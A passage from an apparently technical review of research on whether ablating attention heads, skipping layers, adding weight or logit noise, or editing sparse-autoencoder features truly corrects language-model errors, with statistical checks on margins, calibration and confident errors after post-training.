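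Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits (groups of components that together produce an answer) compete within the model. Removing a few heads would settle the competition, but removing too many would destroy the last working circuit. They say this needs more research. Removing heads with very positive scores also helped, which complicates the explanation. The scores reflect which heads' patterns are associated with right and wrong predictions, but a head can have a very informative pattern without pushing the logits in the direction its score suggests.

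Another problem is that the right answer on the line-ending task is presumably always a line ending, so any removal that made the model produce line endings more often would correct errors there, regardless of the code. On the text-string task, where the right answers vary, the best gain was less than half as large.

The headline gain of 13.6 percentage points (271 of 2,000 predictions) also depends on sampling equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. The paper reports only net changes, so the real split is unknown, but suppose the intervention corrected 350 of the 1,000 wrong predictions and spoiled 79 of the 1,000 right ones. At the same rates, a model that is right 80% of the time would gain 70 correct predictions in every 1,000 and lose 63, so its accuracy would rise by only 0.7 points. The paper does not report margins, so we can't tell whether the corrected predictions had small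 ones before the intervention.

### Skipping and repeating layers

In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) rearranged whole layers separately for each question. Their search starts from the normal layer order and makes a series of edits, each skipping up to four layers or repeating a block of up to four. It runs the model with the edited order and checks the answer against the answer key. The search rewards an order that gives the right answer, with a small deduction for length, and spends more of its trials on edits that have done well.

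They tested Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and a smaller model, OLMoE, on multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly. After a search, a question counts as correct if the search found at least one order that gave the right answer.

| Model | Test | Unchanged | Skipping only | Repeating only | Both |
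|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE base | ARC-Easy | 24.8% | 76.8% | 49.8% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3 3B base | ARC-Easy | 27.8% | 75.4% | 65.4% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | ARC-Easy | 76.0% | 92.8% | 89.2% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | mathematics, easiest level | 10.0% | 44.2% | 30.0% | 84.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | mathematics, hardest level | 12.4% | 13.4% | 21.6% | 47.8% |

These figures don't measure the accuracy of an improved model, because the search checks the answer key for every question and can keep trying orders until one happens to produce the right letter. The ARC-Easy results look very much like the product of this trial and error. All six tested models ended at 95.8%, although OLMoE started at 24.8%, about what guessing among four options would give, and another model started at 76.0%. If the search were uncovering knowledge already in each model, the stronger models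 should have finished ahead.

The mathematics results are more interesting, because a random change is much less likely to produce a right number than a right letter. But this search also used the answer key and many attempts. There is also no clear sign that the hardest problems needed extra steps of computation. On those problems, repeating layers helped more than skipping them in the two Llama models trained to follow instructions, but skipping helped more in the other four models.

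Such an experiment can't show any losses, because the search can keep the normal order whenever it already works. Li, Li and Zhou report that more than 75% of the originally right answers also stayed right in some shorter model. This fits the evidence that answers with large margins tolerate considerable damage, but the search scores orders only on correctness and length, so it provides no margins to check this against. In practice, a model would have to choose the order before anyone knew the answer, so the important test would be how many answers that choice corrected and how many it made wrong.

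### Sign errors that no single head controls

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied another kind of one-token error, in which a model writes one plus or minus sign wrongly in a long calculation and does everything else correctly. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave the determinant of a matrix as 323 instead of 83 because of a single wrong minus sign. They tried to find the parts of the model responsible for these errors, but mostly could not correct the errors by removing those parts.

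The study examined five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on determinants and integration by parts. For each solution, it replayed the model's own text up to the sign and measured the margin, which is the logit of the written sign minus that of the opposite sign. When the written sign is wrong, an intervention has to overcome this margin to correct it. The study reports the margin for its errors, so readers can compare it with the shift that each removal causes.

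In every model, MLP blocks in the last quarter of the network contributed most to the written sign. Zeroing candidate attention heads one at a time lowered the sign's lead by at most 0.46 logits. That is enough to correct a wrong sign only if it led by less than half a logit, and Agarwal and colleagues counted a sign's origin as confirmed only when the sign led by at least 2 logits. Removing the contribution of a single late layer also had almost no effect, except at the end of Llama 3.3 70B.

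Removing the contributions of five late layers together had a much larger effect in some models. In Llama, the wrong sign's lead fell by 4.25 logits on determinants and by 7.09 on integrals. The drop on integrals was about 15 times the largest effect of any single head. In Qwen2.5-72B, the lead fell by 2.52 logits on determinants. None of the 40 random sets of five layers removed as a control matched the chosen set's effect in any of these three cases. In Mistral-Small and Phi-4, removing the chosen layers had almost no effect.

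Phi-4 is the clearest example of why a removal can fail. On determinants, its written sign had a median lead of 17.8 logits, built up over about 15 late layers. When Agarwal and colleagues ablated the 15 layers that contributed most, the lead fell by only 1.34 logits, less than a tenth of the median, so the typical sign would stay the same. As with self-repair, the contributions measured in the intact model poorly predicted the effect of removing those layers.

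A stronger intervention did correct many errors in the other models. Agarwal and colleagues identified the direction in the residual stream that separates plus from minus, and subtracted a large amount of it at several late layers to make a minus less likely. A random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 signs. They also applied the intervention to solutions that had been right:

| Model and task | Minus signs flipped in wrong solutions | Minus signs flipped in right solutions | Plus signs flipped in right solutions |
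|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, determinants | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, integrals | 81% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, determinants | 28% | 42% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small, integrals | 76% | 75% | 93% |
| Phi-4, determinants | 3% | 1% | 4% |

In Llama and Qwen, the intervention removed minus signs whether or not they were right, and it flipped right ones more often than wrong ones. It is a one-sided shift, and someone who tested it only on errors would have mistaken it for a repair. (Even in the wrong solutions, 9 of Llama's 42 flips on determinants replaced a right sign with a wrong one.)

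Agarwal and colleagues registered 29 predictions for these tests before they scored the held-out solutions, and 23 came true, including the prediction that Phi-4 would resist. The negative result for attention heads is therefore hard to attribute to a careless search, but it doesn't contradict the single-head corrections that Li and colleagues found. Agarwal and colleagues intervened only at the token where the model writes the sign. Li and colleagues zeroed heads at every position, and many of the heads that mattered were in early layers, where they could affect all the later ones. An early head could therefore contribute to sign errors in a way that an intervention at the final token would miss. Zeroing heads at every position in the sign-error solutions would test this, and the leads that Agarwal and colleagues measured already show how large a shift each correction would need.

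## Testing whether a correction is more than a near tie

Most of the corrections above came from searches that tried many heads, layers or layer orders and kept those that worked. A large enough search will correct some wrong answers even if the changes are unrelated to the errors, as long as the right answer scored only slightly below the wrong one. A correction is stronger evidence that the change addressed the error when the right answer was further behind and when the same change helps on other questions.

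### How many corrections luck produces

Suppose a model has 1,000 attention heads, and removing any one of them shifts the signed margin on a given question by random noise. The shifts are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 logits. The table shows what happens if someone removes each head in turn:

| Right answer behind by | Chance that one given head corrects it | Expected number of heads that correct it | Chance that at least one does |
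|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 23 | almost certain |
| 0.3 | 0.13% | 1.35 | 74% |
| 0.4 | 0.003% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.00003% | 0.0003 | 0.03% |

With a gap of 0.2, an experimenter could mistake any of 23 heads for the source of the error. Repeating the run doesn't expose the mistake, because removing the same head would correct the same answer again. The correction comes from a chance match between that head and that question, which doesn't carry over to the next question.

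The largest of 1,000 such shifts is typically about 0.32 logits, and the largest of 10,000 is only about 0.39, so trying more single heads barely increases the largest shift. But if the shifts add together, removing the ten heads with the most helpful shifts moves the margin by about 2.6 logits. A correction that needed ten hand-picked heads is therefore weaker evidence than one of the same size from a single head.

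Real heads are not independent, because they all feed the same later layers. This changes the chance of getting at least one correction, but not the expected number. In the extreme case where every head shifts the margin by the same amount, either all 1,000 heads correct the answer or none do, so the chance of at least one correction falls from 74% to 0.13%.

Heads also differ in how strongly they affect the margin, which can matter more. Suppose the shifts from ten of the heads have a standard deviation of 0.87 and those from the other 990 have one of 0.05. The overall standard deviation is still 0.1, but the chance of correcting an answer 0.5 behind rises from 0.03% to about 96%. The table is only a rough guide, so an experimenter should use the shifts measured for the actual heads.

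### Five checks, in order

The experimenter should record how many logits the right answer was behind before the change, along with the margin shifts from every change tried, including those that failed. If most removals move the margin by about 0.1 logits and removing one head corrects an answer that was 2 logits behind, noise of the usual size is not a plausible explanation. In a long written solution, the margin should be measured at the first token where the outputs before and after the change differ.

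A test of a correction should count losses as well as gains, by running the same change on questions that the model already answered correctly. A paired significance test can then show whether the gains exceed the losses by more than chance would explain.

The controls should be **matched random components**, from the same layer as the tested component and with outputs of about the same size. Otherwise the comparison may only show that components with larger outputs move margins more. Each control also needs the same treatment as the tested component, such as mean ablation at the same token positions.

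A head chosen because removing it gave the largest gain on one set of questions should be scored on another set, because matched controls don't remove the inflation that comes from picking the best result. Suppose removing any one head changes 20 of 200 answers between right and wrong, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Removing the best of 1,000 heads will then typically give a net gain of about 14 correct answers, or 7 percentage points, on the questions used to pick it, but the expected gain on new questions is zero.

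One test is to reword the prompts and reorder the options. Removing a head that pushes the model toward A can correct questions on which the model wrongly chose A. If reordering moves the right answer to A, the same removal can make the model wrong. New questions in the same format may not reveal this if their right answers fall on each letter equally often as before.

### Random changes to all the weights

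In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added Gaussian noise to all of a trained model's weights and found that many of the altered copies did better on a given task. In their account, a large trained model is surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists, each good at some task, and random guessing is enough to find them.

The RandOpt method makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model and scores each on 200 training questions. It keeps the best 50, has each answer the test questions, and takes the most common answer. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 10.8% to 63.6%. The single best copy scored much lower than the vote of 50.

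Gan and Isola checked whether the gains came only from better formatting. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, RandOpt reached 86.7%. Corrected formats accounted for 19.0 points and newly solved problems for 12.3, while only 0.7% of the problems went from right to wrong. Gains and losses are far less balanced here than after rounding. But the test compares one original answer with a vote of 50 copies, so it doesn't show that any single copy gained so much and lost so little.

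Their evidence for the thicket comes from scoring individual copies. The share that did at least as well as the original rose with model size, from 0% at 0.5 billion parameters to 64% at 32 billion on the school problems, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown. If the noise were as likely to raise a copy's score as to lower it, about half of the copies would do at least as well as the original, or slightly more because ties count. Much of this rise may therefore only reflect large models' tolerance of the noise. The share of copies that improved by a set amount, such as 5 points, also rose with size, which is harder to explain by tolerance.

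They also found that the copies' rankings on different tasks became less correlated as models grew, which they interpret as specialization. Rankings based on luck would also be uncorrelated. To tell specialization from luck, one could split a single task's questions in half and check whether the same copies do well on both halves.

### The same gains from random logit biases

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) replied with *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, which reproduced the gains without relying on nearby specialists. They left the network unchanged and gave each "copy" a random number for every token in the vocabulary. They added these numbers to the logits at every step of every answer, then selected and voted as before.

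Random logit biases are a very good control for near ties because they contain no information about the question and can change a token only by overcoming the gap between its logit and a rival's. If each bias has a standard deviation of 0.25, the gap between two tokens shifts with a standard deviation of about 0.35. By the Gaussian rule, a rival that trails by 0.25 then overtakes the leading token 24% of the time, and one that trails by 1 does so only 0.2% of the time. Most of the selected copies of the Qwen models had biases of this size. The researchers also used larger biases, up to a standard deviation of 8, which can overturn much bigger leads.

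The table gives accuracy from the matched comparison, which used 5,000 copies and a vote of 50 for both methods. The last column shows accuracy for a simpler method that samples 50 answers from the unaltered model and takes a vote without selection.

| Model and task | Unchanged | Random weights | Random logit biases | Sampling and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
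| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, competition mathematics | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, chemical reactions | 28.6% | 42.6% | 39.8% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Countdown | 12.5% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, chemical reactions | 6.3% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 2.5% |

The two kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. The logit biases were better on three and worse on three. A larger lead in the main text, 81.3% against 74.7% on competition mathematics, comes from a smaller search with 1,000 copies.

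Noise unrelated to the question can correct this many answers because a written solution contains many word choices, some of them nearly tied, and changing one token can lead to a different solution. If 20 of 50 solutions reach the right answer and the other 30 are spread over many wrong answers, the right answer wins the vote, even if the model's usual solution is among the 30.

This doesn't work for a single choice between two options. Symmetric noise changes fewer than half of the copies' answers, so a vote over enough copies returns the original answer. The gains were indeed small, at most 3 points in the matched comparison, on a task that asks only for the order of five sentences.

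The gain in the last row of the table came from selecting copies biased towards the most common class of reaction, and has nothing to do with chemistry. The task has ten classes, and always naming the most common one scores exactly 31.9%. Comparing the result with the score of a constant answer is enough to detect this problem.

The two papers disagree about sampling and voting. Gan and Isola report that it scores 66.8% with OLMo on Countdown, barely above the unchanged model, while Dufour and colleagues report 92.0% using the original authors' released code. If the second figure is right, that result requires neither special weights nor selection. Selection helped on Countdown with the smaller Qwen model, whose sampled answers were less reliable.

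### Any single component will do

Dufour and colleagues also restricted the weight noise to one part of the network at a time. Noise in any single layer of OLMo recovered much of the Countdown gain, and the later layers did best. Within the first layer, they tried individual weight matrices:

| Part of the first layer that received noise | Share of the full gain recovered |
|---|---|
| Matrices that write to the residual stream | about 100% |
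| Attention value matrix and MLP input matrices | 96–99% |
| Attention query and key matrices | 85–89% |

The query and key matrices change the output only by changing where attention goes, which may explain their smaller effect. Every component also helped in the Qwen models, although in the smallest one the query matrix added only 1.4 points on school mathematics, compared with 7.6 for the value matrix.

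Adding noise almost anywhere in the model gives a similar result after selection and voting, so the gain is weak evidence about the chosen component. Someone who had tested only the value matrix might have concluded that it was impairing the model. A matched control therefore needs the same selection and voting as the component under test. These experiments added noise rather than removing components, so they don't rule out that a particular ablation corrects a particular error.

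On new Countdown questions, individual copies of OLMo selected for their scores did little better than random copies. The best copy gained 11 points on the questions used to choose it but only 2.4 on new ones. In a separate test on new questions, selected copies averaged 69.7%, compared with 69.4% for random copies and 67.7% for the original model.

Selecting a change on old questions can only help on new ones if the same change is applied to both. A noisy copy of the model and a model with a certain head removed both meet this condition. Ordinary sampling does not, because it draws new random numbers for every answer. A search that picks a different layer order for each question also fails, because it provides no single order to reuse on new questions.

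### What the first-order argument shows

Dufour and colleagues explain the similar results with a first-order approximation. If the weights change by a small amount, each logit changes roughly in proportion, and the effects of the individual weights add up:

new logits ≈ old logits + J × change in the weights,

where J is a table of rates that gives how fast each logit changes with each weight. A small change anywhere in the network therefore amounts to a set of logit shifts.

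This also provides a derivation of the Gaussian rule for random weight noise. The margin shift is then a weighted sum of independent normal numbers, which is itself normal with mean zero. If each weight receives noise with standard deviation s, the standard deviation of the margin shift is

σ = s × length of the margin's gradient,

where the gradient lists how fast the margin changes with each weight. Each question has its own gradient and hence its own σ, which is one reason why a single σ for a whole test is only approximate.

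To test the approximation, they ran OLMo on fixed Countdown solutions and looked at every position where weight noise changed the top token. At a noise level of 0.001, the approximation correctly predicted the new token in 89.7% of cases. This fell to 75.9% at 0.002, 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006.

RandOpt used noise levels of 0.001 to 0.003, so the approximation works well for part of that range. But Gan and Isola measured how common the improved copies were at 0.005. The percentages don't transfer exactly because the models differ, but the argument is clearly weakest for the experiments that most directly support the thicket.

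The argument also doesn't show that the shifts carry no useful information. A small step of ordinary training also changes the logits to first order, and the model can learn from it. The rates in J depend on the text, so weight noise can raise a token's logit in one context and lower it in another, whereas a fixed logit bias shifts it in the same direction in every context. The stronger evidence is the direct comparison, in which fixed biases did about as well.

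### What survives from each side

The accuracy gains are real, since Dufour and colleagues reproduced them with the original code. They show that such gains don't require specialists near the trained weights, but acknowledge that useful structure may still exist there. They tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters, while the trend in Gan and Isola's data continues to 32 billion.

Equal accuracy also doesn't prove that both methods correct the same questions. Dufour and colleagues partly addressed this by applying both kinds of noise together. If the two methods corrected different errors, using both should usually have beaten using either alone, but on 9 of 12 model-task pairs it matched or trailed the better single method. Listing the questions each method corrected would test this more directly.

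Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer another explanation. They studied LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weight matrices. When they kept only the part of LoRA's effect that was the same for every input, 85% of the accuracy gain remained. They then trained one vector per layer and added the same vectors for every question. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, this method averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the unchanged models.

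Gröger and colleagues claim that this explains neural thickets, because a trained model already has the ability and needs only a push to use it. Their result shows that applying the same shift to every question can produce real gains on new questions. But they trained their vectors, so the result doesn't establish that random noise produces similar ones.

### Features that predict errors

Random noise is an extreme case because nobody chose the changed parts for a reason. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) started with more promising components in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*. They looked for sparse-autoencoder features whose activity predicted wrong answers in Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, then tested whether changing those features corrected the answers.

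The study uses most of the five checks. It covers eight multiple-choice datasets, three prompt templates and four orders of the options. It uses separate questions for choosing features and testing them. The researchers discarded features that mainly tracked the prompt's format, the answer's letter or the topic. They chose 55 features from about 81,000 candidates and compared them with randomly chosen active features. They changed one feature at a time, setting it to zero, setting it to its average or increasing it by one of three amounts.

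| Where the change was made | Features | Interventions | Gains | Losses | Wrong to wrong | Mean absolute margin shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options | selected | 41,280 | 35 | 36 | 31 | 0.187 |
| Question and options | random | 28,545 | 8 | 13 | 13 | 0.146 |
| Last prompt token | selected | 2,500 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 0.154 |
| Last prompt token | random | 9,950 | 18 | 22 | 19 | 0.237 |

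In the question and options, the selected features moved the margin more than the random ones and corrected 0.189% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for the random features. But the selected features also made 36 right answers wrong, so there was no net gain. At the last prompt token, the random features moved the margin more.

The threefold difference in corrections also shrinks when each pairing of a feature and a question is counted only once. Each pairing received all five changes, so it could produce up to five corrections. The selected features' 35 corrections came from 14 of 8,256 pairings (0.17%), while the 8 corrections in the random comparison came from 8 of 5,709 (0.14%). The selected features' corrections tended to appear under more than one kind of change, which is some evidence of a stronger influence.

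The size of the change accounts for part of the difference in margin shifts. After Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for this, the baseline margin and several other factors, the pooled difference fell from 0.041 to 0.021 logits and was no longer distinguishable from zero. A difference of 0.049 logits remained for changes made only in the options. The adjustment matters because the random features were not individually matched for size or frequency of activity.

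Few answers changed because most wrong answers were far from a tie. The 1B model answered 56.2% of the test questions wrongly, and on 52.0% of all questions it gave a wrong option a probability of at least 70%. The right answer was therefore at least 0.85 logits behind, several times the average shift, on more than nine in ten of its errors. The 4B model answered fewer questions wrongly (41.4%), but it also gave a wrong option at least 70% in most of those errors, or 39.3% of all questions.

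Features that shifted the margin more still corrected few answers. The researchers adapted HalluSAE, another method for finding features associated with errors, and its features moved the margin by 1.76 logits on average at the last prompt token. They corrected 0.33% of the wrong answers, about the same as random features did at that token, and most of these features had failed the screening for format and topic. When the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options, the direction of the selected features' margin shifts was also no more consistent than that of random features.

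Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, found even weaker effects from single features. They chose 300 features for their activity and their correlation with correctness, then ablated them one at a time. The ablations changed calibration error by about 0.01 percentage points on average and had negligible effects on accuracy. Strengthening the 128 features that had seemed most useful lowered accuracy by 0.12 points.

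Miao and colleagues conclude that information about correctness is spread over many features. In support of this, a small network trained to read all the activations at once improved accuracy by adjusting the answer probabilities. But accuracy could also barely change because gains and losses cancel out. Tiwari and colleagues changed 8.1% of answers by removing 16 features together, so small sets of features can matter in some settings. Counting each feature's gains and losses separately would show which of the 300 had no effect.

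## Judging how far to trust a confident answer

Most wrong answers in the Gemma experiments had large margins, and changing one feature at a time flipped almost none of them. Someone who sees only the probabilities can't tell such an answer from a confident right one. A large margin, stability under perturbation and correctness are separate properties, and an answer can have any one without the other two.

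### Confident answers that hold and confident answers that give way

Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, rounded the weights of Qwen3-0.6B to 8 bits and ran this copy on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. They also ran a 6-bit copy on the same questions, and the 8-bit copy again with the options shifted by one place. The table shows three of the questions on which the 8-bit copy was most certain. Each figure is the probability of the answer the 8-bit copy first chose.

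| Question | First answer | 8-bit copy | 6-bit copy | 8-bit copy, options moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these is a characteristic of a developed country? | wrong | 97.2% | 96.1% | 29.4% |
| What mainly determines a state's foreign policy, according to systemic theories? | wrong | 85.5% | 23.8% | 32.1% |
| What happens to the water vapour in rising air? | right | 81.6% | 30.9% | 76.4% |

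The first answer is wrong, but the coarser rounding barely affected it. Its probability is 97.2%, so the runner-up has at most 2.8% and the margin is at least 3.5 logits. In the 6-bit copy, the margin was still at least 3.2 logits. The second answer is wrong and fragile, since an option with 23.8% cannot be the most likely of four. The third answer is right, but its probability also fell by more than half, so a large fall does not prove that an answer is wrong.

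An answer that is stable under one kind of change may not be stable under another, as the last column shows. Rounding did not change the answer about developed countries, but moving the options by one place cut its probability from 97.2% to 29.4%.

A confident answer can also depend on a single attention head. Suppose two answers each lead by 4 logits, which means a probability of 98% if there are two options. In the first case, twenty components contribute 0.2 each. In the second, one head contributes 5 and everything else together contributes −1. If the later layers' contributions don't change, removing the largest contributor leaves the first answer ahead by 3.8 and the second behind by 1. This difference isn't visible in the original probabilities, which are the same in both cases. An answer that depends on one head may well be right, for example when a question asks for a name from a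 passage and only that head retrieves the name.

There is little published evidence for the single-head case. In *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) masked random heads in one layer of Qwen3-4B and ranked tokens by how much the resulting predictions disagreed. On each of four tests, ablating the most influential head for each token changed 14% to 25% of predictions for the 200 tokens with the most disagreement, compared with at most 1% for the 200 with the least. But this disagreement correlates with ordinary uncertainty (the rank correlation was about 0.9 on one test), so many of the tokens whose predictions changed may already have had small margins.

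### Why margin size does not measure robustness

Suppose someone multiplies all of a model's logits by 4, for example by making every entry of the unembedding matrix four times as large. An answer that led by 1 logit now leads by 4, and with two options its probability rises from 73% to 98%. Suppose also that removing a certain head cut the original lead by 1.2, which was enough to change the answer. The head's effect passes through the same enlarged matrix, so removing it now cuts the lead by 4.8 and still changes the answer.

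In general, if a perturbation shifts a margin m by e, the answer changes when m + e is below zero. Multiplying both m and e by a positive constant c doesn't affect whether the answer changes, because c × m + c × e is below zero in exactly the same cases. In the Gaussian rule, m and σ are both multiplied by c, so m/σ stays the same.

A margin therefore means little unless you know how far the perturbation moves margins in that model. Comparing raw margins between two models can also be misleading, because one may produce larger logits. Within one model, margins can still indicate which answers are more likely to change.

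The argument applies only to perturbations inside the network, before the multiplication. If someone instead adds fixed amounts to the final logits, as in the random-bias experiments on neural thickets, a larger margin does make the answer harder to flip.

### What a stated probability is worth

Multiplying the logits also changes calibration without changing any answers. For example, if a model assigns 73% probability to its answers on a set of questions and gets 73% of them right, it is well calibrated on that set. If multiplying the logits raises the probability to 98%, the model is overconfident, because it still gets only 73% right.

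The usual measure of this mismatch is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the answers. Suppose one bin holds 60 answers with an average confidence of 90%, of which 45 (75%) are right, and another holds 40 answers with an average confidence of 60%, of which 24 (60%) are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

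A developer who has questions with known answers can remove much of this error. Khan and T used half of their questions to fit a formula that converts three measures of confidence into a probability that the answer is right. On the other half, the formula cut calibration error from 0.181 to 0.014 for Qwen3-0.6B and from 0.212 to 0.021 for Qwen3-1.7B.

But recalibration did not help tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC for detecting the smaller model's errors was about 0.68 both before and after. Calibration describes groups of answers: of 100 answers with a well-calibrated confidence of 95%, about five are wrong, but all 100 have the same confidence, so it can't be used to identify those five.

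### Confident errors after post-training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, studied how calibration changes in post-training, the stage in which developers train a base model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. They compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions that the models had to answer from memory. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and called an answer confident if this was at least 0.95.

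| Model | Confident answers, base / post-trained | Share of those that were wrong | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,475 / 5,499 | 3.9% / 24.8% | 0.097 / 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,935 / 6,908 | 2.6% / 25.6% | 0.042 / 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,444 / 5,592 | 2.6% / 10.7% | 0.018 / 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1,746 / 5,326 | 3.2% / 10.5% | 0.017 / 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,831 / 8,788 | 3.7% / 23.5% | 0.066 / 0.371 |

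In the paper's headline result, post-training multiplied the number of confident errors by 10 to 35. Part of this increase arose because the post-trained models gave more confident answers overall, both right and wrong. The second and third columns, calculated from the published counts, separate this effect from the change in the chance that a confident answer was wrong, which rose by a factor of about 3 to 10. As a result, even if a 95% threshold worked well on a base model, one in four of the answers that pass it after post-training can be wrong.

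Post-training did more than scale up the logits, because accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors to the changed weights, since even without the chat format, three post-trained models made 4 to 14 times as many as their base versions. But dropping the chat format also removed 47% to 83% of these post-trained models' confident errors, so the format accounts for more than their summary suggests.

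They suggest how training could widen margins without adding knowledge. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common post-training method, uses pairs of responses and trains the model to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The push weakens as the gap between the two grows, but it never reaches zero. On the scale used in the training formula, the push is 12% of its maximum at a gap of 2 and 0.7% at a gap of 5. Long training can therefore keep widening the gap even when the model has no basis for choosing.

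To test this, Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO for ten passes over the data. The average margin rose from 3.61 after the first pass to 4.51 after the tenth, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. A version that capped the gap kept its accuracy at 47.6%. It made 35% fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO after eight passes, but only 2% fewer after one. The experiment is good evidence about excessive training but explains less about the models in the table. The researchers did not ablate any components, so it remains unknown whether the wider margins made the answers harder to change from inside the network.

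Few of the confident errors were near ties with the right answer. The right token ranked first in less than 4% of them, and in over 35% it was outside the top 50. In Mistral-7B, the margins also followed the same pattern across layers for confident right and wrong answers. When the researchers converted each layer's running sum into logits, the margins stayed near zero for the first 85% of the layers and then passed 4 within about three more layers.

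### Sampling again is a different test

Huang and colleagues then checked whether the confident errors were due to chance. They sampled ten new answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens slightly more than the model's own probabilities do. The new samples gave the same false answer in 68.4% of cases.

In practice, a stable answer often means one that stays the same when resampled, which differs from stability under perturbation. Resampling draws again from the same output probabilities, while an internal perturbation alters the network, which then produces new probabilities. In the rescaling example, an answer that leads by 1 logit loses 27% of random draws between two options. Multiplying the logits by 4 reduces this to 2%, but every ablation still has the same effect on the top choice. Likewise, the two answers that led by 4 logits would look identical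 under resampling, even though one of them depends on a single head.

The 68.4% is also less informative than it seems. The researchers sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. A token with a probability of 95% exceeds that threshold alone, so the sampler had to choose it. If every token in an answer is that likely, the answer must recur. The errors that did not recur probably contained at least one less likely token, which an average can hide. For example, a ten-token answer with nine tokens at 100% and one at 60% has a geometric mean of 95%.

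The result does show that asking a post-trained model the same question again is a poor way to catch its confident errors. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread, detected errors with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but 0.51 in post-trained ones, hardly better than guessing. For one Llama model, a vote over ten samples removed only 6.8% of the confident errors.

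### Stable miscalibration

Perturbing a model's internals might still expose errors that resampling misses, if confident wrong answers are less stable than confident right ones. Okutomi (2025) disputes this assumption in *False Fixed Points*, arguing that some errors are "stable miscalibration", meaning that the model returns to the same wrong answer after a disturbance.

A simple feedback system shows that a stable answer can be wrong. Suppose an internal value z becomes 0.5z − 1 at each step, and the answer is Yes if z ends up positive and No otherwise. Wherever z starts, it settles at −2. If something pushes it up to −1, it moves to −1.5, then −1.75, and back towards −2. The answer is No every time, even if the correct answer is Yes. The example doesn't show how often language models behave this way.

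Okutomi had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini answer 532 yes/no factual questions and give its confidence in each answer. He selected 40 questions that it had answered correctly and 40 that it had answered wrongly, all with a confidence of at least 80%. He then ran these questions through three open models, added a little random noise to the vectors that represent the input tokens, and measured how far the last token's internal state moved relative to the noise.

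The right and wrong answers moved by nearly the same amount. In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026), a workshop paper on the same questions, the averages for right and wrong answers were 16.8 and 17.1 in Llama 3.1 8B, 15.0 and 15.3 in a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Llama, and 4.5 for both in Qwen2.5-7B. All three differences were compatible with zero. The 2025 paper tested the stricter claim that the groups differed by less than 10%. The data supported this for Llama and Qwen but not for the DeepSeek model, where the wrong answers could have moved up to 13% more.

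These studies are weak evidence about a model's own confident errors. The questions were divided into right and wrong using GPT-4.1 mini, so Llama may have answered many of the "wrong" ones correctly. Confidence was a number the model wrote down rather than a logit margin. Okutomi measured how far the internal state moved rather than whether the answer changed, and Jung and colleagues found that internal states moved nearly the same distance whether or not the answer flipped.

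In a side result, a prompt that asked the models to look for missing evidence lowered the movement in all three, from 17.0 to 10.2 in Llama. When GPT-4.1 mini received a similar prompt and could decline to answer, confident errors fell from 21.1% of questions to 6.4%, but it declined to answer 43% of them. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.9% to 67.4%.

### Finding fragile answers by masking heads

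The strongest evidence that perturbation can expose confident errors comes from the same study by Kim and colleagues. They compute their score, ASMI (attention-subnetwork mutual information), as follows.

1. The model writes its answer in the ordinary way, taking the top token at each step.
2. At a layer about 60% of the way through the network, they zero each of the 32 heads with a probability of 15%, which removes about five heads.
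3. They repeat this with 40 random sets of heads, and each time record the probabilities that the altered model gives at every position of the original answer.
4. For each position, they calculate the mutual information, a measure of how much the 40 predictions disagree.
5. They reduce the score where the predictions differ only between similar tokens, such as "sleep" and "sleeping", and average it over the answer.

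The mutual information is

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions.

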